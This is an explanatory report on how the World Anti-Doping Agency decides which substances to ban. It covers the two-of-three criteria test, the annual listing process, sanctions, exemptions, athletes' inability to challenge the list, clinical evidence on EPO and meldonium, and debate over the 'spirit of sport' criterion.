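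Writing the chip rules took a lot of work. In its 2023 revision, the bureau answered 43 public comments on 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the original rule and that other companies might "over-comply" by stopping legitimate sales. The bureau rejected this complaint but simplified the calculation. It agreed with another commenter, who pointed out that the rule measured operations per second without defining an operation. The revision still contained an error, since the bureau said in one answer that it would keep the interconnect criterion, which the new text removed.

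These complaints are partly about complexity. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates a law's complexity from the question of when the law gets its content. A speed limit is a simple rule, and the chip test is a complicated one. A standard can also be simple or complicated, depending on how many distinctions the court draws when applying it.

A two-of-three test can therefore be a rule, a standard or a mixture, because the number of criteria required is exact but the criteria may not be. In the earlier example, with two precise criteria and one open one, a company could predict the result for 68 of the 100 capabilities and would have to wait for an official's judgement on the other 32. If the authority published its reasons for each decision, companies could learn to predict many of those 32 as well, but companies trying to evade the test would also learn from them.

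## How does the anti-doping agency decide what to ban?

WADA can add a substance to its Prohibited List if the substance meets two of three criteria, but WADA alone judges whether each criterion is met, and athletes cannot appeal that judgment. The version of the World Anti-Doping Code that takes effect on 1 January 2027 makes WADA's control more explicit.

### The test in the Code

Article 4.3 of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* applies three criteria to substances and to methods, such as blood transfusions:

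- Performance: the substance or method, alone or combined with others, "has the potential to enhance or enhances sport performance".
- Health: using it poses "an actual or potential health risk to the Athlete".
- Spirit of sport: using it violates the spirit of sport, which the Code's introduction describes with a list of values.

None of the three criteria is compulsory, so WADA could ban a drug that does nothing for performance if the drug endangers health and violates the spirit of sport. Another article limits this a little. Under that article, WADA bans some substances at all times because they could enhance performance in future competitions or hide other drugs. Read literally, the article lets WADA ban a drug with neither effect only during competitions.

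A substance that meets two of the three criteria becomes a candidate for the list. The Code requires WADA only to consider candidates. The agency then makes an overall judgement, and it can leave off a substance that meets two criteria or even all three.

Masking agents, which hide other drugs from laboratory tests, fall under a separate rule. If WADA determines that there is scientific evidence that a substance could mask a banned one, the substance goes on the list, whatever its effect on performance or health. This strictness makes sense because an athlete with a good masking agent could get round many other bans at once. With masking as a fourth yes-or-no question, there are 16 possible combinations of answers. Eight include masking and lead straight to a ban, and another four make the substance a candidate for one.

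### How much depends on "potential"

If the Code required proof that a drug makes athletes faster or stronger, WADA could rarely ban a new one. Olivier Rabin, WADA's director of science, said in a 2016 interview with the website LawInSport that testing banned drugs on elite athletes would be unethical, and that the existing studies often involve people who are ill. He said some substances have almost no research, so the experts have to reason from similar compounds. The word "potential" in the Code lets them act on that kind of evidence.

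But the Code sets no minimum dose, probability or size of effect, so almost any medicine counts as a potential health risk. Aspirin, for example, can cause stomach bleeding. The phrase "could lead to" in the American bill on superintelligence has the same problem.

The example in the previous section shows what this does to a two-of-three rule. There, a harmless item had a 20% chance of meeting each criterion, and the rule restricted 10.4% of harmless items. Suppose instead that 90% of harmless substances meet the health criterion. Of those, the rule restricts the 36% that meet at least one of the other two criteria. Of the remaining 10%, it restricts only the 4% that meet both of the others:

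0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.328

False alarms roughly triple, to 32.8%, although the rule still asks for two criteria.

WADA can be more careful than the wording requires. When its experts reviewed pseudoephedrine, a common cold medicine, some studies found that it improved performance and others did not. Rabin said the dose explained the difference. Studies using 60 to 90 milligrams found little effect, while those using 160 to 240 milligrams found some improvement, depending on the type of exercise. WADA ran its own studies and set a threshold so that athletes could still treat a blocked nose. It used the multi-criteria test to identify the substance, then a single threshold to separate ordinary use from doping.

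### The yearly cycle

Rabin described a cycle that begins each January, just after the new list takes effect. A group of experts reviews the problems and comments it has received and chooses which to examine more closely. Suggestions can come from sports federations, governments or national anti-doping organizations. The US Anti-Doping Agency, for instance, wanted a ban on thyroid medication, but WADA left it off the 2016 list.

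In April the experts meet for two days, draft the next list and review the substances WADA is monitoring. WADA circulates the draft for comment until the end of July. In 2016 it was getting more than 100 comments a year, which filled 40 to 50 pages. Some come from groups of countries. For example, scientists from states that have joined the Council of Europe's anti-doping convention pooled their comments on the draft 2025 list and proposed revisions.

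The experts meet again at the end of August to settle the final draft. They have no formula for weighing evidence. Rabin said that a paper in *Nature* or *Science* counts for more than an online article without peer review, and that the experts look for an overall trend when studies conflict. Opinions from different countries can be "180 degrees apart", partly because a drug that needs a prescription in one country may be sold without one in another.

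The draft then goes to the Health, Medical and Research Committee, which can change it before recommending it to WADA's Executive Committee, which votes in mid-September. WADA publishes the list by 1 October, and it takes effect on 1 January. The Executive Committee voted on the 2026 list on 11 September 2025, according to World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List*, and WADA published it on 24 September, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List*. That gave athletes 99 days to check their medicines and apply for exemptions.

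The expert group includes sports doctors, pharmacologists, toxicologists, physiologists and laboratory specialists. Rabin said that WADA's president, its director general and the chair of its Health, Medical and Research Committee choose the group's members. Sports bodies and governments propose members for that committee, and the Executive Committee approves them. WADA's leadership therefore chooses the scientists who advise it, although they come from outside the agency.

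The Executive Committee is a political body, with representatives of governments and the International Olympic Committee. It approved the 2027 list with limited changes on 10 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026). The United States had no vote because it had automatically lost its seat after failing to pay its 2024 contribution.

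The cycle is slow if a drug appears at the wrong time. If a laboratory found a new stimulant in November 2026, the experts could discuss it in January 2027 and put it in the April draft. Under the normal timetable, the ban would then start on 1 January 2028, almost 14 months after the discovery. WADA can revise the list sooner, since the Code requires it to publish the list "as often as necessary", but it still has to consult governments and sports bodies, and a revision normally takes effect three months after publication. Some new drugs need no revision because the list already bans whole categories, such as anabolic agents.

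### Different kinds of ban

The list bans some substances at all times and others only in competition. Some bans apply only to particular sports. Under WADA's *Prohibited List 2026*, the competition period normally starts at 11:59 p.m. on the day before the event and ends once officials have finished collecting samples. If a stimulant is banned only in competition, an athlete can take it on Wednesday but breaks the rules if a sample collected at Saturday's race still contains it.

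The list also sorts substances by how likely athletes are to take them for reasons unrelated to sport. These labels affect the punishment, as the figures for the 2021 Code in WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process* show:

| Label | Which substances | Usual suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specified | Those that the list singles out | Four years, or two if the athlete proves that the use was not intentional |
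| Specified | All others, such as stimulants in cold medicines | Two years, or four if the anti-doping organization proves intent |
| Substance of abuse | Those that people often abuse outside sport | Can be three months, or one if the athlete completes a treatment programme |

The first two rows differ mainly in who has to prove intent. An athlete who tests positive for a specified substance and offers no explanation is normally suspended for two years, while one who tests positive for a non-specified substance is suspended for four. Athletes can reduce either suspension by showing that they were not significantly at fault. Methods, unlike substances, are non-specified unless the list labels them otherwise. Drafts of the 2027 Code added a three-year suspension for reckless use and a fixed two-month suspension for a first violation involving a substance of abuse.

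This grading lets WADA ban a substance without treating every user as a cheat. It also makes a false alarm less harmful, though even a two-year ban takes up a large part of an athlete's career.

### Watching before banning

WADA can also monitor a substance without banning it. Under its monitoring programme, it publishes a list of substances that laboratories must look for in athletes' samples. The laboratories report what they find, but a positive result is not a violation. At least once a year, WADA gives federations and national anti-doping organizations anonymous figures for each sport. When WADA adds a substance to the programme, laboratories may also recheck old samples and data.

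For example, WADA will keep monitoring the weight-loss drugs semaglutide (sold as Ozempic) and Mounjaro in 2027 without banning them, though it warns athletes to be "very careful" with them (O'Donoghue, 2026, *GLP-1s avoid anti-doping listing*).

WADA can monitor banned substances too. It might look at how often athletes train on a stimulant that is banned only in competition, or whether they combine several drugs at low doses, a practice called stacking. The results could lead WADA to extend a competition-only ban to training.

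Monitoring measures how many athletes take a substance, which is not one of the three criteria. If half of all cyclists took a useless vitamin, the figures would rise without showing any effect on performance or health. Widespread use is still a reason to investigate, because athletes may know something that isn't in the published research. Monitoring also gives WADA an option between a ban and doing nothing, and it puts little burden on athletes who take the substance for ordinary reasons.

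### Exemptions for medical need

An athlete who needs a banned drug for a medical condition can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. If the athlete gets one and keeps to its terms, a positive test for that drug is not a violation. A separate standard sets the medical criteria for an exemption, which include showing that no reasonable permitted treatment is available.

To get an exemption, national-level athletes apply to their national anti-doping organization and international athletes apply to their sport's federation. A federation must recognize an existing national exemption if it meets the standard. If the federation refuses, the athlete has 21 days to ask WADA for a review. Meanwhile, the exemption remains valid at national level but not at international events. If a federation refuses, the athlete can usually also appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the main international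 tribunal for sporting disputes. If the organization doesn't decide within a reasonable time, the delay counts as a refusal under the Code, so the athlete can appeal.

Exemptions correct some of the list's false alarms one athlete at a time, and the substance stays banned for everyone else. They don't help an athlete who has no medical need for a drug but thinks WADA should never have banned it because it is harmless and doesn't improve performance.

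Athletes can also be penalized for failing to apply for a medical exemption. The second draft of the 2027 Code proposed a flat two-month suspension for those who would have met the medical criteria, even if they couldn't show that no permitted treatment was available. WADA's drafters worried that athletes would have less reason to apply in advance if there were no suspension.

### Why athletes cannot challenge the list

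The Code makes WADA's decisions about the list final. An athlete cannot contest a substance's inclusion, its category, whether it is banned at all times, or whether it counts as a specified substance. The clause applies to individual athletes through national rules that repeat it. New Zealand's version, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *The Prohibited List*, uses almost the same words.

The clause used to be narrower. The version that Cornelius (2012) quoted ruled out challenges based on particular arguments, such as the argument that a substance did not enhance performance or endanger health. A lawyer could have argued that it still allowed other challenges, for example that WADA had skipped the required consultation. By 2021 the clause ruled out "any challenge" and gave the old arguments only as examples.

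Athletes kept raising the subject anyway. Rabin said in 2016 that when doping cases reach court, someone will ask why a substance is on the list, and that WADA regularly faced such questions. A clause in a sporting code can limit what a sports tribunal considers, but a national court may decide for itself whether to accept that limit. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine*, the legislature in Quebec, where WADA has its headquarters, passed a private bill confirming that the agency's decisions are immune from civil litigation. WADA said that it needed the law because of "a number of expensive and time-consuming legal challenges".

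Making the list final has advantages. If every tribunal could decide whether a stimulant enhances performance, a runner in one country might go unpunished while a runner in another was suspended for using the same drug. Each case would need its own pharmacologists, which would favor athletes who could pay for the best ones. A final list also lets athletes know before the season what they may take.

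The main objection is that the agency writes the list and is also the only judge of whether the list follows its criteria. Most elite athletes must accept the Code to compete, so they can't avoid a mistaken ban by refusing the rules. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer can ask the EU courts to review a decision that its model poses systemic risk.

A limited right to challenge new listings would keep most of the advantages. Athletes' representatives could, for instance, ask an independent panel to review a listing between its publication in September and the start of the ban in January. A successful challenge would change the list for everyone, so the rules would stay uniform and doping hearings would not have to reconsider the listing. The panel would need to work quickly, and it would have as little research to draw on as WADA's experts do. Under the current Code, any interested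 person can comment on the draft list, but nobody has a right to a reply.

### What changes in 2027

A marked-up version of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* allows a comparison of the 2021 and 2027 texts:

| Provision | 2021 Code | 2027 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and health criteria | "Medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience" | WADA's determination, after consulting its expert group |
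| Spirit of sport | WADA's determination | The same |
| Masking agents | Medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience | Scientific evidence |
| Challenges by athletes | None | None |

WADA presents the change to the first row as a clarification. In its summary of the draft, it says that the decision to list a substance was never open to challenge, and that the new wording makes clear that WADA also determines whether a substance meets each criterion. The legal effect is probably small, because the 2021 text already gave WADA "sole discretion" over whether a substance met two criteria.

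The change could matter more outside court. Under the 2021 text, a scientist who found no good studies of a drug could say that WADA had not met its own definition, even though no athlete could win a case with that argument. From 2027, WADA meets the definition by consulting its experts and making a decision. The experts will presumably still read studies, but the performance and health criteria no longer mention evidence, and WADA does not have to follow their advice.

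The new duty to consult the expert group offers some protection, because Article 4.3 did not previously mention the group. The evidence requirement for masking agents will become stricter, since experience alone will no longer be enough. WADA will therefore need scientific evidence to ban a drug for hiding steroids, but the Code won't explicitly require any to ban one for acting like a steroid.

### What WADA explains

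With each new list, WADA publishes the list of monitored substances and a summary of the main changes with explanatory notes. Sometimes it publishes more. Rabin said, for example, that it had published its work on pseudoephedrine in the scientific literature. He also described the process as an attempt to be more open than the International Olympic Committee had been when it ran the list.

Article 4 does not require WADA to give reasons for a ban. WADA does not have to state which two criteria a substance met, or publish the experts' advice, the comments on the draft or any disagreement among the members who voted. The 2027 revision does not change this.

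Because WADA doesn't say which criteria each drug met, mistakes are hard to correct. Suppose new research shows that a banned drug has no effect on performance. If WADA listed the drug for performance and health, it now meets only one criterion and no longer qualifies. If it met all three, it still qualifies. The researchers can't tell which case applies, so they don't know whether their result should change the list. WADA could fix this by naming the criteria beside each entry. That would give athletes very little help in finding unlisted drugs that work in the same way, though a fuller explanation might help some of them.

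## Is there evidence that banned substances meet the criteria?

Good trials show that some banned drugs, such as anabolic steroids, improve the performance of trained athletes. But nobody has published a well-designed trial for about half the classes on the Prohibited List. EPO, a drug notorious in cycling, made no clear difference in a test race up Mont Ventoux. None of this proves that WADA broke its own rules, because the Code requires only a potential to improve performance, and a substance can qualify on the other two criteria instead. WADA doesn't have to publish its reasons, so outside researchers have had to look for the evidence themselves.

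### What the trials show

Heuberger and Cohen (2018), in *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances*, applied the standards of clinical medicine to the 23 classes of substances on the 2018 list. They looked for trials that randomly assigned trained participants to the drug or a placebo, without the participants or the testers knowing who got which. The trials also had to measure performance itself, such as a race time, or something that predicts it well.

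This ruled out two measures common in sports science. Maximal oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a person can use during exhausting exercise, poorly predicts which of several trained athletes will win. Time to exhaustion, or how long someone can keep going, varies a lot when the same person repeats the test.

Heuberger and Cohen found evidence that five classes of banned substances improve athletic performance. Growth hormone improved sprinting, but only in untrained people. They found no well-designed studies for 11 classes and evidence of no benefit for the remaining six.

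| Class | Example of the benefit | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anabolic agents | 10–20% more strength in the bench press and squat | 3 | 91 |
| Beta-2 agonists (asthma drugs), at high doses | Up to 6% more peak sprint power | 3 | 39 |
| Stimulants, at high doses | 2% faster over 1,500 metres | 2 | 29 |
| Glucocorticoids | 11% more force in one-legged hopping | 1 | 10 |
| Beta-blockers | 13% better shooting | 1 | 33 |
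| Growth hormone | 4% more sprint capacity, in untrained people | 1 | 64 |

The 11 trials had 266 participants, 202 of them trained. Heuberger and Cohen concluded that no class of banned substance had been shown to improve endurance, though many people would count a 1,500-metre race as a test of endurance.

The evidence that narcotics and growth factors have no benefit is also thin, so researchers don't know whether either class helps. For narcotics, it comes from one trial in which eight cyclists rode five kilometres after a spinal injection of fentanyl. For growth factors, the main study used untrained people and did not compare their results with the placebo group's.

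However, some drugs in the 11 classes without good studies resemble better-tested ones. Aromatase inhibitors, for example, raise a man's testosterone by about a quarter as much as a strong course of steroids does, which is a reason to expect some effect on strength, though nobody has measured it. Another of the 11 classes consists of drugs that no government has approved for human use, so it would almost certainly lack trials. Diuretics made trained runners slower, but they are on the list largely because they can hide other drugs, and the Code has a separate rule for substances that do this.

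Later reviews reached similar conclusions. An update, *Dealing with doping. A plea for better science, governance and education* (Heuberger, Henning and colleagues, 2022), found evidence of benefit in trained athletes for 5 of 18 classes, from 12 trials with 304 participants. It grouped the substances differently, so the higher proportion doesn't mean the evidence improved. *The Inclusion in WADA Prohibited List Is Not Always Supported* (Bezuglov, Talibov and colleagues, 2021) examined four substances that WADA had banned fairly recently: meldonium, trimetazidine, xenon and cobalt. It found a lack of evidence that any of them affects athletes' performance or health.

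### The EPO trial

EPO is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Doctors use a manufactured version to treat anaemia, and many professional cyclists of the 1990s and 2000s have admitted taking it to ride faster. *The clinical pharmacology of performance enhancement and doping detection in sports* (Heuberger, 2019) describes a trial that Heuberger and his colleagues ran in 2016 and published in 2017.

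The researchers recruited 48 well-trained male amateurs aged 18 to 50 and randomly assigned half to EPO and half to a placebo. Each man had one injection a week for eight weeks. The researchers adjusted the EPO doses to raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, by 10–15%. They also varied the volume of the placebo injections to hide who was on the drug.

In the maximal test, the resistance on an exercise bike rose by 25 watts every five minutes until the rider had to stop. In another test, the men tried to produce as much power as they could over 45 minutes. About 12 days after the last injection, 44 of them rode 110 kilometres together and then raced 21.5 kilometres up Mont Ventoux, a Tour de France climb. The last column of the table shows the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well.

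| Test | EPO | Placebo | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal power | 352 watts | 341 watts | 10 watts more | 3 to 17 watts more |
| Average power over 45 minutes | 283 watts | 277 watts | 6 watts more | 1 watt less to 13 watts more |
| Mont Ventoux | 1 h 40 min 32 s | 1 h 40 min 15 s | 0.3% slower | 8.3% faster to 9.6% slower |

EPO also raised maximal oxygen uptake by about 5% compared with the placebo. Heuberger concluded that the drug improved a laboratory measure without improving the kind of riding that decides races, and that any effect on a race was "at best very small".

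The race result alone can't support that conclusion. On a 100-minute climb, the plausible effect ranges from about eight minutes faster to almost ten minutes slower. When planning the trial, the researchers calculated that a gain of 0.17 watts per kilogram of body weight would save a professional about two minutes on Mont Ventoux. That is more than enough to matter, but the race was far too imprecise to detect it.

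The 45-minute test was more informative. It gave a best estimate of 0.06 watts per kilogram and a plausible range with an upper limit of 0.16, just short of the gain the researchers were looking for. But even a gain of 0.06 would save that professional roughly 40 seconds, if the time saved is proportional to the extra power.

### What the critics said

Several sports scientists criticised the trial within days. Mark Burnley, a physiologist at the University of Kent, called it "quite frankly, awful", Yeager and Lindsey report in *That EPO Study You're Reading About May Not Tell The Full Story*. Critics complained that the researchers recorded the riders' training but did not control it. Random assignment should even out differences in training on average, but it may not with only 24 men in each group. The EPO group trained for 4.9 hours a week and the placebo group for 5.9. That difference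 could be chance, but it could also have hidden some of the drug's benefit. Critics also pointed to the wind, which blew at 85 kilometres an hour at the summit. It probably didn't favour either group, because it affected both, but it made the race times less precise.

A more serious objection is that the trial may have tested the wrong kind of effort. Yeager and Lindsey argue that professional races are often decided by short attacks at close to maximal power, where the trial did find a gain. Rob Child, who worked with professional cyclists, told them that oxygen supply may limit a Tour de France rider more than an amateur, whose heart or breathing muscles may give out sooner. Heuberger's data showed no sign that the strongest riders gained more from EPO, but none of them was a professional.

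*Erythropoietin on cycling performance*, a 2017 letter by Sperlich, Calbet and Holmberg, cites "substantial evidence" that raising haemoglobin by altitude, drugs or transfusion improves endurance performance. But some of the studies that found a benefit from EPO are weak. In *Haemoglobin Mass and Running Time Trial Performance after Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Administration*, trained men ran about 6% faster after taking EPO and were still about 3% faster four weeks later. In *Exogenous erythropoietin increases hematological status, fat oxidation, and aerobic performance in males*, eight men improved in time trials while taking EPO during 28 days of hard exercise. Both studies compared the men with their own earlier results, so practice, training or the expectation of a benefit may explain part of the improvement.

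Alberdi-Garciandia and Santos-Concejero (2025), in *Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Effects on Well-Trained Athletes’ Endurance Performance*, reviewed ten studies of erythropoietin (EPO) published since 2010. Maximal performance improved in four of the seven studies that measured it. Performance below maximal effort improved in three of seven, a result they judged inconclusive. EPO probably helps at maximal effort, but whether it helps athletes win long races is still uncertain.

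### Why trials may never settle the question

WADA's defenders have a good argument for banning drugs without stronger evidence. Athletes who compete under the Code can't take a banned drug even for research, so studies can't include the people whose performance matters most. Some athletes also combine several drugs or take them for years, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers copy that. If WADA waited for results, athletes could use a new drug freely in the meantime.

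Ethical concerns limit research on banned drugs but don't rule out every trial. In one of the steroid trials, volunteers took 600 milligrams of testosterone a week, far above a medical dose. Heuberger offers his EPO trial as a model for testing other banned drugs. He and Cohen accept that some studies are impossible but think many others could go ahead.

Small gains are harder to detect. A 1% improvement would save a minute on Mont Ventoux, easily enough to win a race. The margin of error in Heuberger's race was about 9% either way, and cutting a margin of error to a ninth takes 81 times as many people. A similar race would therefore need about 3,500 riders to measure an effect to within 1%. Researchers could manage with fewer by having each rider race several times in steadier conditions, but 48 would probably still be too few.

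The Enhanced Games, a competition that permits doping, provide only weak evidence that the drugs don't improve performance. The founder had promised to break world records, but athletes broke only one in 22 events in Las Vegas in May 2026, according to Bangor University (2026). The swimmer who broke it had taken drugs but also wore a type of swimsuit that has been banned for about 15 years, AusSMC's *Sport or circus?* reports. Three "clean" athletes won, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026). But a drug could make a swimmer 2% faster and still leave him well short of a world record, and nobody knows how the same athletes would have performed on a placebo.

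WADA can most easily defend its list by pointing to the Code's wording, which requires only a "potential" to enhance performance. EPO raised maximal power in a well-designed trial, which is surely enough to show that potential. But many other substances would also meet this standard. Heuberger and colleagues cite an analysis which concluded that even placebos could go on the list. They also point out that caffeine, which clearly improves performance, is allowed.

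*Neurostimulation, doping, and the spirit of sport* reports that some writers on doping want enhancement to become a compulsory criterion. If WADA made that change and also adopted Heuberger and Cohen's standard of proof, only five of the 23 classes would clearly stay on the list for their effect on performance, and EPO would not be one of them. If it made the change but kept the word "potential", the list might hardly shrink. The standard of proof can therefore matter more than the number of criteria a test requires. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose between requiring proof that a model has helped with real attacks and accepting a test score that suggests it could.

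### Evidence of harm

EPO meets the health criterion more easily. Using it to restore patients' haemoglobin to normal levels has increased their risk of stroke. In Heuberger's trial, it raised the blood levels of two substances involved in clotting by about 8% each. None of the riders suffered serious harm, but 24 men are too few to reveal a rare danger. If the drug caused a stroke in one user out of 100, a group of 24 would have no strokes nearly four times out of five.

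EPO could therefore stay on the list for its health risks and its conflict with the spirit of sport, even if it did not improve performance. But Heuberger and colleagues consider WADA's use of the health criterion as arbitrary as its use of the performance criterion, because so little research examines the risks to athletes in particular.

### Meldonium

A Latvian institute developed meldonium in 1974, originally for livestock, and doctors later prescribed it for heart disease. People in Russia and several nearby countries can often buy it without a prescription. It lowers the body's supply of carnitine, which cells need to burn fat, so they burn more sugar instead. Sugar yields more energy for the same amount of oxygen, which could in theory help an athlete who is short of oxygen. Malm and Svensson (2026), in *Meldonium and human sport performance*, point out that the drug could also harm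 endurance athletes by using up their stored sugar sooner.

WADA put meldonium on its monitoring programme in 2015. At that year's European Games in Baku, only 23 of 662 athletes declared that they were taking it, but laboratories found it in 66 of 762 samples, or about 9%. In September, WADA announced that it would ban the drug from 1 January 2016, citing "evidence of its use by athletes with the intention of enhancing performance".

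Laboratories reported 515 positive tests for meldonium in 2016. The number fell to 79 in 2017 and has since stayed between 63 and 111 a year, except in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted testing. Some of the athletes who tested positive in early 2016 may have stopped taking meldonium before the ban took effect. It can stay in the body much longer than WADA had expected, so someone who took a last pill in December could fail a test weeks later. After the surge in positive tests, WADA acknowledged this and advised caution with low concentrations in samples from before 1 March 2016.

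Monitoring failed to prevent the mistake because it measured how many athletes had meldonium in their urine, not how long the drug stays in the body. If WADA had studied that before the ban, it could have told athletes when to stop taking meldonium or set a minimum concentration from the start.

Scientists still disagree about whether meldonium improves athletic performance. *Meldonium Supplementation in Professional Athletes* describes metabolic modulators, the group that includes meldonium, as offering "substantial benefits for athletic performance" because they help the body use energy better. In one study, mice given a high dose swam up to 73% longer before exhaustion, but half that dose had no clear effect. Grindeks, which makes meldonium and has a commercial interest in getting it off the list, maintains that the drug cannot improve athletic performance.

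Malm and Svensson found only one placebo-controlled trial of meldonium in healthy athletes, a Russian study of 20 elite biathletes and cross-country skiers. Over 15 days, the meldonium group's fitness scores and mood got worse. But the researchers had assigned the athletes by their results in an exercise test instead of at random, and the meldonium group started out about 17% fitter. Some of its decline may be statistical, because people chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time. Malm and Svensson think it is too early to say whether the drug works, which seems right.

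### Does widespread use show that a drug works?

WADA said it banned meldonium because athletes were taking it to try to improve their performance, but it cited no evidence that the drug worked. Malm and Svensson conclude that the decision rested mainly on how many athletes took meldonium and on theories about how it works. Heuberger and colleagues suggest that the agency may have been reacting to the drug's popularity in Russia and other Eastern European countries, when WADA had good reason to suspect state-supported doping in Russia.

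A drug's popularity among athletes is some evidence that it works, since athletes may notice a benefit before researchers do. The strength of that evidence depends on how often useless drugs become popular too. Suppose athletes try 100 drugs, of which 20 work, and 60% of the effective drugs and 30% of the useless ones become popular. Then 12 of the popular drugs would work and 24 wouldn't, so a popular drug would have a one-in-three chance of working, compared with one in five for all the drugs tried. If only 5% of the useless drugs became popular, the chance would be three in four.

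Meldonium could easily have become popular without working. It was cheap, legal and familiar, and many athletes believed that it helped them recover. Their choices also weren't independent, since athletes on the same team often share a doctor. If 50 skiers take a drug because two doctors recommend it, their use reflects only the opinions of those two doctors.

Athletes may also be poor judges of what a drug does to them. After the race up Mont Ventoux, Heuberger's team asked the riders which treatment they thought they had taken. Only 9 of the 23 men who had completed the EPO course thought they had taken EPO, as did 6 of the 24 on the placebo. Professionals who take larger doses and know their bodies better might have guessed more accurately, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on what athletes say they feel.

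Athletes' use of a drug after it is banned is even weaker evidence that it works, because they can take the ban as a sign that it does. Heuberger and colleagues warn that banning a substance may unintentionally promote it. If WADA treated the positive tests since 2016 as further proof that meldonium works, it could be relying on a belief its own ban helped create.

A particular danger of a two-of-three rule is that one fact could be used to meet two criteria. An official could count widespread use of a drug as a sign that it improves performance, and also as a violation of the spirit of sport because the athletes meant to gain an advantage. WADA has not said whether it reasoned this way about meldonium, but the Code doesn't forbid doing so.

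Widespread use of a drug is a much better reason to run a trial than to ban it. While WADA was only monitoring meldonium, elite athletes could have joined a trial without breaking any rule, but the ban ended that opportunity. The opportunity still exists for the weight-loss drugs WADA is monitoring now.

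## Is "the spirit of sport" too vague to serve as a criterion?

Under the two-of-three rule, a ban on a drug that does not improve performance depends on the "spirit of sport", the vaguest of WADA's criteria. WADA relied on this criterion in 2022 to keep cannabis on the Prohibited List. Its published reasons show that the wording puts few limits on what WADA can decide, and athletes cannot challenge the decision.

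### The Code's list of values

The 2021 Code, which applies until the end of 2026, describes the spirit of sport as the pursuit of human excellence through "the dedicated perfection of each Athlete's natural talents". It lists 12 values: athletes' rights; character and education; community and solidarity; courage; dedication and commitment; ethics, fair play and honesty; excellence in performance; fun and joy; health; respect for rules and laws; respect for oneself and other participants; and teamwork. Earlier editions listed the same values except athletes' rights.

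The 2027 edition, in WADA's marked-up text, has 20 values in three groups:

- Values found "in and through sport": community, equality, fun and joy, respect, and solidarity.
- Values that athletes demonstrate: accomplishment, commitment, courage, discipline, excellence in performance, fair play, honesty, and personal responsibility.
- Values "embedded in anti-doping programs": athletes' rights and responsibilities, cooperation, education and knowledge, fairness, health, respect for human rights, and respect for rules, laws and justice.

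Neither edition ranks the values or specifies how many of them a substance must violate. Words such as "including" leave room for values that aren't listed. The passage ends with the statement that doping is "fundamentally contrary to the spirit of sport". This can't help WADA decide what to ban, because the Code defines doping as breaking its rules, and one of those rules is not to use anything on the list.

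The new grouping makes it less clear whether health is still part of the spirit of sport. Health used to be listed as one of the values of the spirit of sport, but it is now listed among the values of anti-doping programmes. If only the first two groups describe the spirit of sport, WADA can no longer treat a health risk as a violation of it, and a health risk alone can't meet two criteria. The text is ambiguous, so WADA will decide how to read it.

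### Objections to the criterion

Kayser, Mauron and Miah, in *Current anti-doping policy* (2007), found that increasingly severe anti-doping controls rested on questionable ethical grounds. One difficulty is that the Code lists many values, which can conflict. Suppose a cyclist breaks her collarbone early in a stage race and takes a banned painkiller to keep riding for her team leader. She shows courage, commitment and teamwork, but she neglects her health and breaks the rules. Officials could cite health to keep the painkiller on the list or courage to remove it. Respect for rules can't settle the disagreement, because the officials are deciding what the rule should be.

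Julian Savulescu, Bennett Foddy and M. Clayton argued in the British Journal of Sports Medicine in 2004 that doping need not violate the spirit of sport. In their view, choosing to improve oneself is part of that spirit, and a drug is one way to do it. They would allow drugs that are safe enough and test athletes' health instead. For EPO, that could mean a limit on the share of red cells in the blood, however the athlete reached it. They also pointed out that natural talent is a matter of luck. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won two Olympic gold medals in 1964, had an inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than most people, so a rival on EPO might only have caught up with him.

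Their proposal does less for athletes who would rather not take drugs. If EPO were legal and worked, a cyclist who refused it would fall behind, so legalizing it could put pressure on cyclists to take it.

Ivan Waddington and colleagues raised a different objection in 2013, that WADA uses anti-doping rules to police athletes' private lives. *Why the war on drugs in sport will never be won* (2015) describes cannabis, ecstasy and cocaine as illicit drugs on the list that do not improve performance. WADA bans them only in competition, but an athlete who smokes cannabis at a party days before a race could still fail a test at the race, probably without having gained any advantage from the drug.

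### The case for keeping it

Camporesi and McNamee (2014), in *Performance enhancement, elite athletes and anti doping governance*, call the complaint about vagueness "unsustainable". They point out that health is also a contested concept, so a demand for exact definitions would count against the health criterion too. McNamee, in *The spirit of sport and anti doping policy*, also rejects the claim that the spirit of sport is too vague to be useful.

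The health criterion is loose too, but a study can show that a drug is safer than people feared, while it is hard to imagine a study showing that a drug is compatible with solidarity.

Other defenders have tried to define the spirit of sport more precisely. In 2012 Sigmund Loland and Hans Hoppeler based the case against doping on fair opportunity, the principle that sport should limit the effect of inequalities that athletes can't influence and aren't responsible for. They added an argument from biology that the body adapts to the stress of training, so the improvement is largely the athlete's own work. An injection of EPO raises the number of red blood cells without that work, so much of the credit belongs to doctors and chemists.

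This account fits the Code's phrase about perfecting natural talents, and it explains the ban on EPO well. It fits Mäntyranta's case less well, because he had no influence over his genes. Loland and Hoppeler could answer that talent is one of the things sport is supposed to measure. But then fair opportunity is not enough to determine which inequalities matter, and the argument depends on a prior belief that natural advantages are acceptable and artificial ones are not.

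In 2019 Loland and McNamee used the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people who disagree about deeper values support the same rule for their own reasons. A parent may oppose steroids because they are dangerous, a coach because they devalue training, and a fan because they make records meaningless. Each can accept the ban without accepting the others' reasons, so a mixed list of values is less of a problem. However, this defence works only where people agree on the ban, and they agree much more about banning steroids than about banning cannabis.

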